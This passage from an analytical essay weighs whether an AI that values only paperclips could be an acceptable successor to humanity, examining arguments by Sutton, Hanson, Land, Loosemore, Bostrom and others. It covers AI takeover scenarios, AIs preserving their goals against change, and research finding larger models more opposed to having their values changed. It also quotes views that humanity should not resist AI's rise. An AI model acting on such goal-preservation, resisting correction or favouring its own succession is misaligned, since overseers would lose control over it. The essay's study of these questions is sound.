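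Sutton's argument in the interview still relies partly on succession being inevitable. He says he is trying to be realistic and to ask how we should feel about it. If nobody can prevent succession, asking whether to allow it seems pointless, but our attitude is not the only question left. If some kind of succession is certain but the kind is still open, then the kind is the main thing people can influence, so they should have a view about which kinds are good.

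Sutton gives separate reasons for a positive attitude. He says people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building intelligence would be a great success in that effort. He then takes what he calls the point of view of the universe and describes four great stages: dust, stars, life on planets, and now designed entities. Humans can make new intelligent beings by having children, but they don't understand how their children's intelligence works. Designers will understand the minds they make and be able to change them, and those minds will design others. He thinks we should be proud of starting this stage.

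A paperclip maximizer is a designed entity and would be very good at designing other machines, so it would bring about the fourth stage as well as any other AI. Sutton has just admitted that bad versions of the transition are possible, but pride in the transition gives us no way to tell them from the good ones.

He then says we can choose whether to see AIs as offspring and celebrate them, or as strangers and be horrified. He sounds most unconditional here, because this suggests that nothing about the AI itself settles which attitude is right. Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and that people would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis, so kinship isn't enough to make a successor welcome.

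Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over who controls states or atom bombs, and that how people feel about change depends on how good they think things are now. He thinks things are "pretty bad" now. Patel pointed out that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change, and that someone living in Russia at the time might have wanted to know what kind of change it would be. Sutton agreed that we should try to make the future good, but he warned against feeling entitled and called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future evolve the way one wants.

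In the last exchange, Patel suggested that parents shouldn't plan their children's careers but should give them decent values, and that people could treat AI the same way. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel doubted it, but thought people could teach honesty and a refusal to do harm without first settling what morality is. Sutton then proposed the principle that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people.

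When pressed, he lets values matter a little. He accepts that the future can go badly and that we should try to prevent this, and the only standard he volunteers is about how the change happens. That standard would rule out a massacre, but it would allow a paperclip maximizer that took over gradually without one.

He had given a more political version of the same view in 2023, at a University of Toronto conference. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best, and suggested treating some AIs, though not self-driving cars, more like citizens than tools. He thought humans and AIs with different goals could live together peacefully, much as humans with different goals already do. He argued against resisting AI's rise, and agreed with another speaker, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, that the aim should be to get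 away from dominance.

Sutton's ideal of coexistence excludes a paperclip maximizer because it would dominate the other citizens. But the advice not to resist leaves nobody to enforce that ideal. Agüera y Arcas told the audience that the historical record has virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That claim seems to depend largely on counting only recorded history, since early humans probably helped drive many species of large animal to extinction before anyone kept records.

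A 2023 survey of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues quotes other, starker remarks by Sutton. He asks why the smartest shouldn't become powerful, and describes superintelligence as an achievement "beyond good and bad." Taken literally, the second remark doesn't support unconditional successionism, which holds that succession is *good*.

Sutton also can't easily rely on the convergence claim. When Patel asked what reward a general learning machine would pursue, Sutton answered, "The reward function is arbitrary", and gave the examples of winning at chess and gathering nuts. He thinks intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, which puts no limit on what the goals are. Elsewhere in the interview he worries that an AI which absorbs knowledge from its copies might take in "hidden goals" that warp and destroy it. Humans who object to succession often have much the same worry,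 that something more powerful will overwrite their purposes.

### Hanson's descendants

Hanson, of George Mason University, has the most developed argument. Frank Lantz, who designed the computer game *Universal Paperclips*, summarises three long conversations in which Hanson defends it against Aaronson, the AI researcher Katja Grace and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. The wording is edited paraphrase, and Lantz asks readers not to treat it as direct quotation.

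Hanson begins by pointing out that human values on family, work, religion, gender and much else have changed enormously. Many people in the ancient world would be upset to learn that their descendants have dropped their gods, talk back to their elders and put romance before family duty. Values will keep changing even if nobody builds AI, and over a long enough time they could become almost anything. So the worry that our descendants will have values we dislike applies to human descendants too.

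Hanson next argues that AIs are descendants too. They learn from human writing, and companies have to make them act as if they share our values to sell them. He thinks children acquire values in roughly the same way, through pressure to behave as though they already had them. He also expects AIs to inherit our quarrels, and to continue the argument between Plato and Aristotle with real feeling. People nonetheless demand more conformity from AIs than they would ever demand from their great-grandchildren.

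Hanson explains the double standard as partiality, or taking one's own side. Some partiality makes evolutionary sense. If you favour your family, you help to spread your genes and habits, so he calls the family a "fertile faction." Favouring people on Earth over people who move into space is different, because it stops your own descendants from spreading. It would be easy to keep everyone at home, since nobody lives in space yet, but that would only limit your own lineage. Hanson thinks favouring biological minds over artificial ones is the same mistake, because AIs can carry our ideas and institutions, though not our genes, and a creature loyal to its lineage will eventually outcompete one loyal to its present form.

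Hanson has argued along these lines for years. In *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, he replies to two writers on AI risk and attributes their fears to accelerating change, which he says increases conflict between generations however artificial or intelligent the next one is. His later post, *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, challenges people who expect AIs to be far less aligned with us than human descendants would be. He says they must also believe that human descendants would be far less likely to kill their elders, even if culture started to change much faster, and he asks how sure they are of that.

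The most recent version is a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that training gives little idea of what an AI will want once it is powerful, and that most things it might want would leave no room for people or joy. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, objects that the same argument would count against any descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones. He doubts that joy is rare, that past training predicts nothing, and that all our influence has to come at the start. He thinks there might be a long period in which people can react to what AIs do and reward the behaviour they like.

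The comparison with human descendants is good up to a point, since it is hard to say why we should approve in advance of a human civilization a million years from now but not of an AI civilization. But the critics in these conversations aren't simply afraid of strangeness. Mowshowitz said he would be "mostly fine" with a galaxy-wide civilization that had the values of China in 2000 BC, though those values would be fairly strange to us. Aaronson pointed out that Yudkowsky's side fears being replaced by something trivial, not merely by something different.

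Lantz puts this objection well at the end of his summary. Besides the slow drift of values, there may be states in which a civilization can get permanently stuck, which he compares to rocks in front of a canoe as opposed to distant shores. A person can be relaxed about which values his descendants end up with and still want to avoid getting stuck. Lantz notes that Hanson himself fears one such state, in which a world government forbids expansion into space to keep values fixed and humanity then slowly decays.

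Aaronson also doubted that he could learn from evolution which partialities he *ought* to have. This seems right, and it matters for the paperclip case. If an allegiance helps to spread your lineage, that explains why such allegiances survive, but it doesn't show that a lineage is worth spreading once it has lost everything you liked about it.

### Would a successful paperclip maximizer be adaptive enough?

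Daniel Faggella, who organises events about worthy successors, interviewed Hanson for his podcast and called the episode "A Successor Must be Adaptive." According to Faggella's summary in *Robin Hanson*, Hanson thinks that humanity is losing the adaptive capacities that made past civilizations robust, and that without a sharp change of course, the present world order will probably collapse and something more adaptive will replace it. The replacement need not be an AI. Hanson has often named the Amish as a candidate, because they have many children and keep their distance from the wider culture.

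A culture or mind is adaptive in this sense if it survives and spreads under the conditions it faces. A paperclip maximizer that has taken over several galaxies seems very adaptive, but Hanson would probably reply that it could never get that far. When Grace raised the example, Hanson called it a cartoonish extreme because he could think of no evolutionary setting that would promote such a creature.

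He has a point if the maximizer faces competition. Suppose that one kind of machine spends all its resources on copying itself and doubles in number every year. Another kind spends a tenth of its resources on paperclips, and so grows by only 90 per cent a year. If the two start in equal numbers, after a century the first kind will outnumber the clip-makers by more than 160 to one.

However, an intelligent maximizer could anticipate this. One reader of a 2018 blog post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano observed that the iron would still be there later, so a maximizer that planned far ahead would delay making paperclips. It could copy itself as fast as its rivals did until the competition was over, and then start making them. A maximizer that had already eliminated its rivals wouldn't need to wait.

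A better reply for Hanson is that copies can stop sharing the original's goal. In *Universal Paperclips*, the player's self-copying probes sometimes stop pursuing paperclips and become "Drifters", which go to war with the player. In *Let's make paperclips!*, Venkat Arun describes how this could happen in a real machine civilization. One machine might put slightly more effort into reproducing and less into clips, or save metal by making smaller ones. With no central authority to stop this, natural selection would favour such machines until paperclips became a relic. Even under a central controller, some rogue machines might survive, as cancers and viruses do, because hunting down every one would take too many resources.

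This shows that keeping a goal fixed across a galaxy would be difficult, but it doesn't rule out a superintelligence managing it, perhaps by checking carefully for errors and destroying any copies that mutated. If one did, the result would be adaptive by any ordinary measure and would therefore pass the test in the title of Faggella's episode.

Hanson's most unconditional remark is that if we fail to control what AIs do in the long run, he doesn't care that much, because they are his descendants. When he said this, Mowshowitz asked him how bad things would have to get before he wished nobody had built them. Hanson's test was whether he would have preferred humanity to live for some further number of years and then go extinct. Asked about the paperclip maximizer in particular, he said he found such judgements very hard to make. But he granted that it would be pretty disappointing if, contrary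 to his expectations, there were just "vast uniformity going to the horizon". The universe already looks like that to him, and he hopes for something better.

So Hanson has two standards for the future, that it be adaptive and that it be complex and interesting. He expects the two to go together, because bigger economies support more variety and because evolution on Earth produced many kinds of creatures where one might have expected a single best design. This is a convergence claim, though it relies on competition rather than intelligence. He is disappointed when an outcome meets only the first standard, as a paperclip maximizer's victory would. That is a mild reaction to the loss of everything, but he clearly does not welcome such a successor.

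### One reader who accepts the paperclips

In a 2018 post, Christiano asked which unaligned AIs would make good successors. He said many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. In his account, these people agree that handing the universe to a paperclip maximizer would be a problem, but don't think an AI would realistically have such uninteresting preferences. This roughly describes Page, Verdon and Hanson.

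One reader replied that Christiano's description didn't fit them. The reader was also happy about AI descendants, but didn't rely on the excuse that paperclip maximizers are unrealistic, and thought they were "not really that bad." The reader would prefer not to be converted into paperclips, but could still be glad that human civilization had left a permanent mark on the universe. The reader argued that humanity will go away sooner or later anyway, and that the values of our biological descendants in a million years might look just as ridiculous to us as paperclips do.

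Another commenter found this hard to understand, and asked why anyone would value leaving a mark that nobody will ever see. The commenter argued that a caveman might find modern life ridiculous, but we live in houses because we want shelter, as he did, and have got better at providing it. Future people could likewise pursue love or beauty in ways we can't understand, and that would still be very different from pursuing no human value at all.

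The first reader doubted that our basic values would survive genetic engineering and mind uploading. The reader also argued that not everyone dies in the paperclip story, because the maximizer itself lives on and "flourishes." The reader probably valued that less than the flourishing of humanity's eventual descendants, "but not by much." The reader still thought the killing would be very bad and strongly preferred that it not happen.

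Christiano answered that he had met this view a few times "in the futurist crowd", but that it seemed pretty rare overall, and that most people seemed to think a universe of identical paperclips was worse than one full of varied conscious beings having fun. He found it much more common for people to think that the paperclip outcome was unlikely. He added that the practical question is how *much* worse a paperclip universe is. If it is halfway between extinction and a flourishing future, preventing it is nearly as important as preventing extinction.

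The reader accused Christiano of confusing two attitudes, since a person can be happy with either of two outcomes and still prefer one. The reader added that paperclips would be pretty good if they got 99 per cent of the way from extinction to flourishing. Christiano conceded he might have misunderstood and said he too thought the paperclips were better than extinction. He wasn't endorsing them by saying so, since an outcome can be better than extinction and still waste almost everything.

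The reader's view is consistent, and it isn't open to the usual accusation that people who like AI successors haven't thought about the bad ones. But it isn't quite unconditional successionism, because the reader doesn't claim that the maximizer's capability entitles it to anything. The reader accepts the paperclips mainly because they expect so little from humanity's descendants. Someone with higher hopes for those descendants could share the rest of the view and still consider the paperclips a catastrophe.

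A different commenter on the same post came close to acceptance for another reason. This person gives great weight to reducing suffering, and said they would be happy with a world with unaligned AI as long as it didn't create lots more suffering. An unfeeling paperclip universe would seem to meet that condition. But the commenter feared that a real unaligned AI might not, because it might build huge numbers of worker minds that feel pain, which is an efficient way to steer them.

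### Near-acceptances, and how many people agree

Other writers come close to welcoming a paperclip maximizer but don't go that far. Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, suspects that a world devoted to paperclips would be "surprisingly rich." It would need mining, space travel, fusion and a great deal of science, and it might need play and art to keep its machines inventive. He points out that evolution selected only for copying, yet it produced friendship and music. But he likes the science and friendship he predicts as side effects, not the paperclips themselves. He also calls an AI that is indifferent to human life plainly catastrophic for humanity.

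The short story *The Last Paperclip* makes the best case it can for the idea that a superintelligence is "aligned by definition", provided that all we care about is whether it is interesting. Its author says in a note at the top that he doesn't advocate making a paperclip maximizer. The essay *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* imagines a civilization of conscious paperclip maximizers who get satisfaction from each new paperclip, and compares their desire to a person's desire for a luxury watch. This argument defends only conscious maximizers.

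The evidence on how many people would welcome a successor whatever it values is very poor. Neyman, in *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, asked people whether, by their own values, the world a misaligned AI creates "rounds to zero" or still has substantial value. One respondent thought AI control considerably better than leaving the distant galaxies unused, and attributed perhaps half of its value to the AI being valuable in itself and the other half to deals the AI might strike with agents elsewhere in the universe. But this answer is about misaligned AIs in general, most of which would presumably want something less trivial than paperclips. A few forum replies are also only enough to show that an opinion exists, not how common it is.

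Twitter polls are little better, because respondents have chosen both to follow the account and to vote. Impressions from inside the industry don't settle the question either. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told an interviewer that he hears quite a lot of AI people say it would be good for AI to replace us. He may well be right, but like the people Sigal Samuel had drinks with, they were talking about AI in general over lunch or at a party, and probably had an admirable successor in mind.

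A useful survey would have to ask whether it would be acceptable for a more capable AI to replace humanity, and whether the respondent's answer would change if the AI cared only about paperclips and felt nothing. Only people who said yes to the first question and no to the second would count as unconditional successionists. No published poll seems to have asked both.

The remaining evidence is Christiano's "a few times", which is one well-connected person's recollection from 2018, and one reader who stated the view in writing. A fair guess is that between a handful and a few hundred people worldwide would accept a paperclip maximizer as a successor, most of them in the online circles that invented the example. Judging by their statements, none of the six best-known candidates is among them, although de Garis has never ruled it out and Sutton has not said which outcomes he would call bad.

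## Would greater intelligence rule out a goal like paperclips?

Lumpenspace, the accelerationist who debated Shapira in 2026, sees no value in a universe full of tiny paperclips, but he is sure it will never exist. He may be right about that, though it leaves the moral question open. If every AI clever enough to take over is bound to want something better than paperclips, the danger described in the objection will never arise.

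Lumpenspace says he is on "Team Intelligence" and wants more intelligence to exist. He thinks there is perhaps a 30 per cent chance that no biological humans will be left, and expects this within about two generations if it happens. He puts the chance of a universe with nothing of value in it at close to zero. The two estimates differ entirely because of what he thinks intelligent machines will want.

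He doesn't expect them to be nice. When Shapira suggested that he must think intelligence tends toward morality, he said no several times, but less than 90 seconds later he said the two go together. He does rule out boring goals. He thinks a superintelligence might build things that look horrible to us, just as a modern city would terrify an *Australopithecus*, and he is glad that no *Australopithecus* had the chance to align us.

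### Boredom, and the ladder from ant to human

Shapira asked Lumpenspace to imagine a program that can plan a strategy toward any target, and a programmer who tells it to pursue paperclips. The program does so for 20 years. Shapira asked at what point it would stop and notice that it was bored if nobody had programmed boredom into it. Lumpenspace replied that such an agent will never exist because it would need godlike abilities and insect-like goals, and he thinks no creature has ever combined the two.

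In his 2009 essay "In Praise of Boredom", Yudkowsky ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the human qualities that a good future most needs. But he thinks human boredom is peculiar. Nobody gets bored of breathing, while almost anyone would get bored of playing one level of *Super Mario Bros.* forever, even if the colours changed slightly each time.

An AI does need something that, like boredom, pushes it to try new things, because an agent that never does will miss better options. A gambler facing a row of slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates should try many of them at first. Once she is confident which one pays best and has little left to learn, she should play that machine for the rest of the night. A paperclip maximizer would similarly experiment with ways of making clips for as long as experimenting was worthwhile. It would then use the best method forever,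 because repeating a method wouldn't make it less valuable to the maximizer.

A better argument for boredom than Lumpenspace's starts from language models, which sometimes get stuck repeating a word because each repetition makes the next one more likely. A useful agent needs some way to break out of such loops. One essayist, who thinks paperclip maximizers are very unlikely, suggests that boredom is this same loop-breaking on longer timescales, and gives 90 per cent odds that AI successors would have a version of it. This makes boredom look less like a quirk of primates. But loop-breaking serves to keep a machine from failing at its task, and a factory whose task is to make paperclips isn't failing when it makes a trillion identical ones.

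Lumpenspace's other evidence comes from comparing creatures. From an ant to a mouse, a cat and a person (he has also started with a thermostat), goals become more varied as intelligence increases. Somewhere around crows or primates, creatures also become able to examine and change their goals. He sees the same pattern among people, and can't imagine the mathematician John von Neumann devoting himself to being the world's best sudoku player.

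Shapira offered Jiro, the chef in the documentary *Jiro Dreams of Sushi*, as an example of an intelligent man who just wants to make perfect sushi. Lumpenspace answered that some people do waste their brainpower, but that the more intelligent people are, the less they waste it. Shapira accepted some correlation between intelligence and not wasting it, but thought Lumpenspace was relying on it for far too much safety.

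For the ladder to rule out paperclips, it has to hold for every possible mind, including ones that engineers design. Everything on it except the thermostat is an animal, and the animals are all related and evolved on one planet. Having many goals may also have led animals to evolve greater intelligence, rather than the reverse. An animal that has to find food, avoid predators, raise young and keep track of its rivals already has many goals, and a bigger brain helps it with all of them. An engineer can increase a machine's abilities without giving it a social life. Chess programs went from narrowly beating the world champion in 1997 to beating everyone easily, and they still only play chess. Lumpenspace could fairly reply that a chess program isn't generally intelligent, but then his evidence about general intelligence comes from only one species.

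### Judging a new goal by the old one

Lumpenspace also thinks that a mind that can revise its goals will do so, and won't settle on paperclips. The standard reply is that an agent has to judge any proposed change of goal by its current goal.

Suppose a paperclip maximizer could rewrite itself to love mathematics. It predicts that keeping its present goal would lead to 10^30 paperclips, and that switching would lead to a few million paperclips and a great many beautiful theorems. Because it hasn't switched yet, it compares the two futures only by counting paperclips, so it keeps its goal. It may understand perfectly well that it would be delighted with the theorems after switching, but that delight doesn't count in the comparison because it adds no paperclips.

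People usually illustrate this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he opposes killing now and can foresee what he would do after taking it. Shapira used a different example. If all he wanted was a billion-dollar mansion, he would willingly turn himself into a better businessman than Jeff Bezos, and he would still want the mansion.

The reply doesn't mean that goals never change. A maximizer might agree to become an agent that wants half paperclips and half theorems if a stronger rival would otherwise destroy it, because half the paperclips would be better than none. Goals can also change without anyone deciding to change them, as when someone takes a job for the money and comes to love the work. Lumpenspace took a similar view in his closing statement, saying that self-improvement puts pressure on the structure of the goals themselves.

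This is the strongest part of Lumpenspace's case. The argument from present goals shows that a maximizer has a reason to prevent drift, and a superintelligence would presumably be good at preventing it. But every superintelligence was once less capable, and at that stage its goals might shift in ways that neither it nor its makers understood. Drift needn't be an improvement, though, since a machine that stops maximizing paperclips might start maximizing staples. Lumpenspace needs the drift to have a direction, and he relies on competition to provide it.

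### Nick Land and the will to think

Near the end of the debate, Lumpenspace conceded that an AI could have an uninteresting goal after all, but said it would lose to AIs that want intelligence. This is a much weaker claim than the one he started with, since it implies that such an AI could exist.

Shapira replied that a paperclip maximizer would also want intelligence, as a means of making paperclips. It would post intelligent sentinels at the edge of its territory, keep a research department to study any aliens it might have to fight, and keep the paperclips in the middle, where it was safe. Lumpenspace pointed out that four or five AI labs are progressing at about the same pace, so any single AI will probably have competitors.

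As with Hanson's argument from competition, the difficulty is that a patient maximizer can put off making paperclips. Until the competition is over, it would build computers, launch probes and improve itself, just as an AI that loved intelligence for its own sake would. Because the two would behave alike, competition can't favour one over the other. So Lumpenspace needs a reason why wanting intelligence for its own sake works better than wanting it as a means.

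One written defence of the position is based on the effort of remembering what a paperclip is. On this account, the concept comes from human offices, so a superintelligence would have to keep translating "paperclip" into new terms as it revised its physics, while a rival that wanted only power or intelligence would not. The translation probably would take some effort, but it is hard to see why it would take much for something with a galaxy of computers, and the maximizer could leave most of it until after it had beaten its rivals.

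Lumpenspace's own answer was that there is no real difference between ends and means, because nature always turns means into ends. He owes this idea to the philosopher Nick Land, who attacked the orthogonality thesis on his blog in the 2010s. Land started from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument, which Land's opponents accept, that almost any goal gives an AI reason to protect itself, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes Land's claim that these "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes." Land thinks that everything creatures value for its own sake began as something useful that grew out of proportion. He also thinks intelligence is the most useful thing of all, so a mind that is free to develop will end up pursuing it.

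Pollack dislikes the future that Land prefers, but grants that Land may be right about how evolution produced our values. He objects to Land's claim that there is no point in looking for purposes outside nature, calling that claim a statement of faith. He adds that if there are no higher purposes, people are free to pick their own, and he would pick human happiness over the growth of intelligence.

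Land's history may count against him. If means regularly become ends, they stay ends even after they stop being useful. People like sweet things because sweetness once signaled energy, and they now pay extra for sweets with no energy in them. Lumpenspace mentioned contraception in the debate as evidence that humans have moved on from wanting to fill the universe with copies of themselves. It is also evidence that evolution can select for one thing and produce a creature that wants another. An AI could likewise come to value for its own sake whatever happened to help it during training, which might be intelligence or some arbitrary pattern that once coincided with a high score.

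Land thought the Gandhi example was too easy, because Gandhi knows in advance what the pill will do. Suppose instead that a pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent and might change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land thought Gandhi must either take this pill or admit that he trusts something more than intelligence. Land also thought refusing would be self-defeating, because Gandhi would have to rely on thought to think through the refusal. One reader of Land pointed out that Gandhi has other options, such as looking for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first trying to work out what it would mean to keep his values. A paperclip maximizer would have the same options and plenty of time to pursue them.

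Land never stated his alternative to orthogonality as a precise thesis, so Jessica Taylor, who takes his ideas seriously, suggests one in *The Obliqueness Thesis*: "Final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases." She rejects it because the standard theory of rational choice requires only that an agent's preferences be consistent with one another. The theory doesn't specify what the agent should prefer, or what it should believe about questions that no evidence can settle. Two ideally rational agents could therefore want opposite things.

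Taylor doesn't think that goals are wholly independent of intelligence either. In her view, real minds don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that stay the same, because an agent has to use its beliefs to describe what it values. If it learns that what it wanted doesn't exist, it has to decide what to want instead. This is probably true of most minds, including ours. A maximizer's idea of a paperclip might therefore change a good deal over a million years, but that is no reason to expect we would like the result any better.

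### Loosemore's incoherent machine

The smiley-face AI faces a different charge. Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, argues that such a machine would contradict itself so badly that it could never become superintelligent. Hibbard had said that an AI able to control the galaxy would be able to tell a smiley from a person. Loosemore's argument is about the AI's attitude to its own mistakes:

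1. A superintelligent AI would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are imprecise, its evidence keeps changing, and it often has to cut its calculations short.
2. When it plans to cover the galaxy in smileys, its programmers tell it that the plan is the result of a design error.
3. If it carries on regardless, it must be treating its own conclusions as beyond question.
4. So it believes that it is fallible and acts as if it were infallible.

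Loosemore thinks that a machine with this contradiction at its core would have made similar blunders from the start, and would never have come to control a galaxy. If it did make progress, it would notice the problem and ask for a redesign. Instead of following a single master goal, the new design would balance a huge number of weak constraints at once, as he thinks human brains do. He says there are about seven billion working examples of that kind of intelligence, namely people, and none of the rigid, logical kind that the doom stories depend on.

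Loosemore also thinks the AIs in these stories are set up to go wrong. Yudkowsky had considered giving the AI a rule to check its plans with the programmers, but worried that it would satisfy the rule by rewiring their brains to make them say yes. Loosemore asks why it wouldn't check with them before doing the rewiring. He says the AI does this only because Yudkowsky has assumed, without saying so, that efficiency ranks above every other rule, when an engineer could just as easily rank it near the bottom.

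A reader of the essay replied with an example. Suppose the programmers tell the machine to maximize B001, their flawed definition of benevolence, and later realise that they should have written B002. The machine can know all of this, but the reader asked why a machine that is maximizing B001 would respond by changing itself to maximize B002. Nick Bostrom says much the same in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he writes that the AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", but understanding this doesn't change what it is trying to do.

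Loosemore replied that his essay had already refuted this argument, but the reader seems to be right. Knowing that you are fallible should make you doubt your beliefs about how to get what you want. An AI that took its fallibility seriously would check carefully that its smileys would hold together. The programmers' protests are excellent evidence of what the programmers wanted, but not of how many smileys the plan will produce. Similarly, a man who learns that evolution gave him a sex drive so that he would have children doesn't conclude that using a condom is a reasoning error.

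The contradiction is real only if the AI regards its makers' intentions as the standard its goal should meet. Engineers could try to build it that way, and Loosemore is right that nothing in the doom stories shows they would fail. But if they succeeded, it would be because of the AI's design, and its intelligence would only help it follow that design.

### Would a superintelligence discover what is worth doing?

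A bolder argument appeals to moral truth. Yudkowsky leaned toward it in 1998, and a few philosophers still find it plausible. It needs all of the following:

1. Some things are objectively worth doing and others are not.
2. A mind far more intelligent than any human would find out which are which.
3. A mind that found this out would act on it.
4. Filling the universe with paperclips is not one of the things worth doing.

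One blogger who defends the argument puts the chance that there are objective moral truths at about 85 per cent, and the chance that the orthogonality thesis is true at about 50 per cent. He still thinks AI has about an 8 per cent chance of ending humanity. His main example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain on a future Tuesday. The man would book a very painful operation for next Tuesday rather than a much milder one for Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, and he knows that the operation will hurt just as much when Tuesday comes. Most people would still call him irrational. The blogger thinks that a sufficiently intelligent mind would see that the day of the week doesn't matter, and would likewise see that paperclips aren't worth maximizing.

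He accepts an alarming consequence of this, which strongly favors successionism. If an AI that understood morality perfectly decided to kill us all, killing us would be right, and he thinks we shouldn't try to avoid it.

Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who argued with Hanson, is sympathetic but more cautious. In the usual story, the paperclip maximizer learns more moral philosophy than any human in order to deceive people, but never uses it to question its own goal. "I acknowledge that this is possible", he writes. "I deny that it's trivial." He adds that the Nazis with doctorates were mostly second-rate scholars, with Werner Heisenberg among the few exceptions. Even if that is true, they all began with human sympathies that education could strengthen, and a paperclip maximizer has no such sympathies.

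Someone can believe in moral truth and still reject the argument. A philosopher who replied to the blogger compared the space of possible beliefs to a spider's web with many centres, each a set of beliefs that fit together perfectly. Reasoning removes contradictions, which moves a thinker toward a nearby centre. Nothing marks the true centre, and from most starting points a thinker would never reach it. On this picture, an AI that began with the goal of making paperclips and thought very hard would arrive at an extremely coherent philosophy centred on paperclips.

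Bostrom's 2012 paper "The Superintelligent Will", which gave the orthogonality thesis its name, also tries to show that the thesis doesn't depend on rejecting objective morality. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve one's ends. He offers three separate ways in which a mind could have as much of this skill as you like and still pursue something worthless:

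- Moral beliefs might have some power to motivate, but a strong enough desire for paperclips could override them.
- The mind might never acquire the beliefs that would motivate it, since being good at planning doesn't guarantee that it will.
- The mind might be so alien that it has nothing resembling human beliefs and desires, in which case the theory of how beliefs move people wouldn't apply to it.

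An opponent has to block all three. Bostrom also says that Parfit's imagined man, who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays, could be superb at getting what he wants even if he isn't fully rational.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, in "Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality" (2022), think this definition creates a problem for Bostrom elsewhere. The usual argument that AI could destroy humanity requires an AI that is intelligent enough to escape all human control and that also has a terrible goal. Müller and Cannon say that people combine the two by using "intelligence" in two senses. The AI that outgrows us has *general* intelligence, like a human's but greater, and could reflect on whether its goals are any good. The AI that sticks to paperclips has only *instrumental* intelligence, and they doubt that such a limited AI could escape human control.

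This is a good challenge to anyone who uses "intelligence" without explaining what it means, but it can be answered. A paperclip maximizer could think about ethics. It could write an excellent paper on whether paperclips matter, conclude that by human standards they don't, and still keep making them. It would have no desire to act on that conclusion, but it doesn't need one to outwit people. So very broad planning ability, including the ability to predict what philosophers will say, seems to be enough for both halves of the argument. Müller and Cannon would have to show that a mind can't understand a reason without being motivated by it, which is the third premise of the argument from moral truth.

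Bostrom defends a claim about which minds are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns that people who worry about AI often treat a defence of the claim that unfriendly AI is possible as a defence of the claim that there is a substantial chance of it. Taylor similarly separates the weak thesis, that possible designs include paperclip maximizers, from a strong one, that creating a mind with a strange goal is no harder than pursuing the goal itself. The paperclip objection to unconditional successionism needs only the weak thesis. Judging whether to expect something like a paperclip maximizer requires looking at how real AIs acquire their goals.

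### What trained models seem to want

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in "Utility Engineering" (2025), asked language models to choose between hundreds of pairs of written outcomes and checked whether each model's choices fit a single scale of value. The more capable models were more consistent. They also agreed with one another more, which Land might take as a sign of convergence, although the more likely explanation is that they learned from much the same text. Larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed later, which is what the argument from present goals predicts and roughly the opposite of what Lumpenspace expects. Training could also make a model more capable and its aims duller. If an automatic grader scored all of a model's work, the model might come to care mostly about getting high scores, a narrower aim than serving users.

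The results from Mazeika and colleagues can't settle the argument. The researchers chose the outcomes, so they couldn't have found out whether more capable models have more goals. A model's choices also don't clearly show whether it wants something for its own sake or as a means to something else. All of these models were trained in similar ways, so the results may reflect how companies train models more than the effects of intelligence. And none of the models was more capable than humanity, so Lumpenspace can say that they are still low on the scale of intelligence. But he did cite current AIs in the debate as evidence that goals become more varied with intelligence, and these results don't support him.

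### A successor species and a paperclip maximizer

Someone can expect AI to turn out well without thinking that intelligence guarantees it. The essayist who explained boredom as loop-breaking takes this view in an essay that divides AI doom into seven layers, two of which are often confused. In one, a new intelligent species wipes us out and then settles the universe, while in the other, a paperclip maximizer wipes us out and turns everything into meaningless squiggles. The essayist thinks both would be terrible for us but sees a large moral difference between them.

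To show how large, he offers a choice of two buttons. The first pauses AI development for 30 years, with a 15 per cent chance of a nuclear war that kills about 95 per cent of people and leaves the survivors unable to rebuild an industrial civilization. The second lets AI development go ahead, with a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies and a successor species takes over. He supposes that this species learned from human culture, has a temperament like ours, and makes a future 70 per cent as good as the one we would have made. He would press the second button, but if the AI were a paperclip maximizer, he would press the first. He is therefore a conditional successionist, and a reluctant one, since he thinks bringing about the successor species on purpose would be an atrocity.

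His choice depends on which kind of AI we are likely to get, so he estimates the odds of six traits. He thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that AI successors would be conscious, and a 90 per cent chance that there would be many of them rather than one. If there were many, he puts the chance that they would care about each other at 99 per cent. He gives 90 per cent to their getting bored, 80 per cent to their not simply hacking their own reward signals, and 90 per cent to their continuing to learn. Multiplying these gives about a 46 per cent chance of all six traits, which he lowers to a third because he thinks he must have left some things out. He then multiplies the odds of each trait being absent and gets about four in ten million as his estimate for the classic paperclip scenario. He admits that this seems a little extreme, and says that he has previously just told people that the chance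 is below 1 per cent.

The second calculation is much less convincing than the first. It multiplies the odds as if the traits were independent, but whatever made an AI lack one would probably make it lack others. If an AI always had either all six or none, the chance of lacking them all could be as high as the chance of lacking any one. The calculation also assumes that a paperclip maximizer must lack all six. Several readers thought that losing just one might ruin the future. Another pointed out that a maximizer could have every trait on the list and still make paperclips. It could be conscious, work in teams, keep learning and refuse to fake its paperclip count.

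The essayist partly concedes this. He is impressed by evidence that different AI models come to represent the world in similar ways, and takes it as a reason to doubt that they will be as alien as Yudkowsky feared. But he grants that models that agree about the world can still have different goals, and that making paperclips could still be one of them.

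## What standards do conditional successionists set for a successor?

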